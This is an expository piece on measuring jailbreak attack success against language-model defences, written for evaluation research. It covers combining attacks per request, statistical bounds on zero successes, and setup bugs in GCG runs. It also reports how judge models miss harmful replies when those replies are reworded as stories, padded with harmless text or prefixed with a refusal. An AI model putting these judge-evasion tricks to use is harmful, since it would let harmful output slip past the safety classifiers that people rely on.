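Defences need outside testers because attacks often fail through mistakes in how they are applied, and developers who expect their defence to work have little reason to look for those mistakes. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-tested earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones. They add that later papers should use the corrected figure for comparison once a re-test has lowered a defence's result. An automated search of the kind proposed as a minimum bar can catch some errors before outsiders test the defence.

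### Combining attacks request by request

Suppose three attacks each succeed on 30 of 100 requests. An attacker who uses all three will succeed on 30% of the requests if the attacks all work on the same ones, and on 90% if there is no overlap. A paper that reports only the best single attack would give 30% in both cases.

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend combining the results for each example before averaging. If *S*(*a*, *i*) is 1 when attack *a* succeeds on request *i* and 0 otherwise, the combined rate over *n* requests is

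(1/*n*) Σᵢ maxₐ *S*(*a*, *i*),

while the best single attack's rate is

maxₐ (1/*n*) Σᵢ *S*(*a*, *i*).

The combined rate is at least the best attack's rate and at most the sum of all the rates. Carlini and colleagues found that for images it is often close to the best attack's rate. Attacks on language models differ more from one another, so the gap between the combined rate and the best attack's rate may well be larger.

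An average over attacks is even less informative, because an attacker doesn't pick a method at random. The original circuit-breakers paper reported an average attack success rate of 9.8% over ten tests on Mistral-7B, but PAIR alone succeeded 23.3% of the time. If all ten tests used the same requests, the share of requests that succeeded in at least one test could be anywhere from 23.3% to about 98%. Narrowing that range would require the results for each request.

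Combining attacks also gives the attacker more attempts, so the undefended model must be tested against the same combination. More attempts can raise the success rate even without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests to Llama-2-7B unchanged, 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged harmful. The earlier study had reported 88% for the best of its 17 jailbreak methods, also with about 50 attempts, though with a different judge.

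### What zero successes means

If an attack fails on all 40 requests in a test, its true success rate may still be well above zero. Suppose the true rate is *p* and the requests are independent. The chance of seeing no success in *N* requests is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*).

For 40 requests this gives about 7.2%. A quick approximation is 3/*N*, which gives 7.5%.

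*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to the sizes of common benchmarks. If none of 520 requests succeeds, the upper bound on the attack's success rate is 0.57%, and if none of 2,100 succeeds, it is 0.14%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 requests with no successes. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995, more than any of the eight benchmarks in that review contains.

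The requests must also be independent. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the same formula to errors in detecting AI-written text, warns that the formula can fail when the test prompts share an origin or when testers decide to stop after seeing the results. Beyer and colleagues describe the 520 requests in AdvBench as highly repetitive. A tester therefore learns less from them than the formula suggests.

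An upper bound on an attack's success rate applies only to the attack tested, however low the bound is. All 2,052 replayed injections failed against CounterSteer, which would give a bound of 0.15% if they were independent, but a search over 24 wordings usually beat the same defence.

### Can the judge be trusted?

Most evaluations use a model to judge which replies are harmful. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four such judges with the majority verdicts of three people on 596 replies. The people considered about 45% harmful. Gao's figures imply that HarmBench's classifier, which was trained for this task, would have reported 53%, and that three small general-purpose models instructed to act as judges would have reported 36%, 8% and 3%. An evaluation that used the last of these models would have missed nearly all the harmful replies, though better instructions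 might have helped, since Gao didn't tune them.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (*Know Thy Judge*, 2025) tested whether a reply's style affects judges' verdicts. They took 100 human-labelled replies, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports and stories. Human labels for the rewritten replies matched the original labels at least 99% of the time. But HarmBench's classifier missed 12% of the harmful replies in their original form and 36% when they were rewritten as stories.

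They then added harmless text before and after the unchanged replies. WildGuard, the most accurate of their four judges on the original replies, went from missing 2% of the harmful ones to missing all of them. Llama Guard 3's miss rate rose from 4% to 28%. There were only 50 harmful replies, so each one counts for two percentage points, but a jump from 2% to 100% is too large to be due to chance.

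These errors make a defence look better than it is. For example, a defence might teach a model to apologise and then answer anyway. In Gao's tests, adding a one-sentence refusal before a harmful reply reversed between 39% and 88% of the general-purpose judges' correct verdicts. It reversed fewer than 1% of the correct verdicts from HarmBench's classifier, but a GCG attack using that classifier's weights reversed 21 of 30 verdicts.

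In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) found many errors in the other direction. They ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests, and kept the replies that the StrongREJECT judge flagged as harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these replies from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful, and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) The raters counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work, so their standard was not especially strict.

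The researchers then gave four other judges 2,746 of the replies, chosen so that half were harmful and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Changing the threshold didn't help, because the judges' scores hardly differed between harmful and harmless replies. Combining the judges didn't help either, as they were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously.

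Judges can still do better than chance on replies in general. Eiras and colleagues measured accuracies between 70% and 93% on their original examples. Schwinn and colleagues also included the HarmBench classifier, one of the judges in that study, but they left out every reply that StrongREJECT had rated safe, including the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Their result therefore applies to replies that one judge had already rated harmful. Those replies determine an attack success rate, so the finding is still serious for anyone who relies on the rate.

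False alarms inflate the measured success rate most for attacks that make many attempts, because a single false alarm is enough to count as a success. Best-of-N, which made up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest success rate in one of the study's comparisons but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

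### How judge errors change a comparison

If a judge catches a share *t* of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, and the true success rate is α, the reported rate will on average be

*t*α + *f*(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that equal judge accuracy isn't enough for a fair comparison. In their example, attacks on two systems truly succeed 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the reported rates are 46% and 60%.

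The same can happen when one system is the defended version of the other. Suppose a useless defence leaves the attack success rate at 30%. The judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies. It catches 90% of harmful replies from the original model but only 50% from the defended one, which phrases them more politely. The reported rate then falls from 30.5% to 18.5%. Now suppose another defence cuts the true rate from 30% to 2% by making the model produce nonsense, and the judge wrongly flags 20% of the nonsense. If the judge still catches 90% of harmful replies, the reported rate is 21.4%, which makes the defence look much less effective than it is.

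Both kinds of bias occur in practice. Beyer and colleagues cite a finding that judges raise more false alarms on models with circuit breakers than on ordinary ones, which makes the defence look worse than it is. They also re-examined a 2024 study of OpenAI's o1 model. An automatic judge scored o1 at about 87.5% for refusing harmful requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 79%. When people checked the replies, the scores were 92% and 90%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Beyer and colleagues still consider the study's overall conclusion sound, because it also used larger internal datasets.

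A tester who knows *t* and *f* can reverse the formula, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

α = (reported rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

If the reported rate is 6%, *t* is 90% and *f* is 5%, the true rate is about 1.2%. But if *f* is 4%, the true rate is 2.3%, and if *f* is 6%, it is zero. The correction therefore helps little at very low rates unless the tester knows the judge's error rates precisely. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is barely better than chance, because *t* − *f* is then close to zero.

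Beyer and colleagues suggest that people check about 100 replies for every new attack or defence. This is enough to find a badly biased judge but not to support a claim that only 1% of replies are harmful. Suppose a judge flags 5 of 500 replies as harmful, and people read 100 of the other 495 and find nothing harmful. By the same reasoning as for zero successes, the 495 could still include up to 13 harmful replies, so the true rate could be 3.6% instead of 1%. For a claim this strong, people should read all 500. This is feasible, since Schwinn and colleagues labelled 2,370 replies themselves.

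### Noise from the rest of the test

Beyer and colleagues find further errors at every stage of an evaluation. Many tests are too small to show moderate differences. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Some researchers use only 40 or 50 requests, often without explaining how they chose them. Developers may also train a defence on requests or target replies that resemble those in the test, which makes the defence look stronger than it is against unfamiliar ones.

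Technical details that papers seldom report can affect results as much as a defence does. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B with 100 requests, using several set-ups that a careful researcher might choose.

| Set-up | GCG's success rate |
|---|---|
| Meta's chat format, with the corrected token filter | 77% |
| The default chat format of a popular software library | 85% |
| Model weights compressed to 8 bits | 71% |
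| No system message | 47% |

With 100 requests, some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. But if a group tested its defence with compressed weights and took its figure for the undefended model from a paper that used the default chat format, it could report a 14-point improvement even if the defence had no effect.

Some bugs in attack code don't show in the visible text. Llama-2, for example, begins each reply with an invisible space token. When Beyer and colleagues left this token out of GCG's target, the attack succeeded on 63% of requests after 250 steps, compared with 91% when they included it.

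Many tests also have the model always choose its most likely next word, whereas chatbots usually choose with some randomness. A model that looks safe in such a test may still give harmful answers in a significant share of real conversations, so testers should sample several replies under the settings that users will get.

Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small tests are useful because they need few resources and can reveal a large effect. Fifty requests are enough to show that an attack succeeds nearly every time, but far too few to show that it succeeds 1% of the time.

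### Why a failed attack is not a proof

No test can try every possible attack. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 suffixes of 20 tokens, and a standard GCG search tries 256,000 of them. Testing more inputs at random would hardly help. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker who searches deliberately may find one quickly. So far, mathematical proofs rule out only narrow classes of attack.

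A failed attack is evidence for a defence, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the attack was to find a weakness if one existed. Suppose 90 of 100 new defences have a serious weakness. With a test that finds nine in ten of these weaknesses, 19 defences pass, of which 9 are weak. With a test that finds only one in ten, 91 pass, of which 81 are weak. Passing the first test lowers the chance that a defence is weak from 90% to 47%, while passing the second lowers it only to 89%.

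### Rewriting a claim

Consider the claim "our defence reduces attack success to 1%". It gives no attacker, model, budget or baseline, and a reader could take it to cover attacks that nobody has tried. Suppose the test behind it was a good one. Its developers could then write:

> On model A, at least one of our three attacks obtained a harmful answer to 5 of 500 requests (1%; 95% upper bound 2.1%), compared with 310 of 500 (62%) without the defence. The attacker knew the defence and had the weights. For each request, each attack could query the system 1,000 times before submitting one final prompt, which the system answered once. We adapted two of the attacks to the defence, and people read all the final answers. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 2% to 5%. We have released the code, the model and the results for each request. We did not test longer conversations, larger budgets or further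 training of the model, and nobody outside our group has yet attacked the defence.

If a later attack succeeds on 60% of the requests, the short claim will be wrong, but the longer one will still accurately describe what these three attacks achieved. Readers will also be able to see which conditions the new attack changed.
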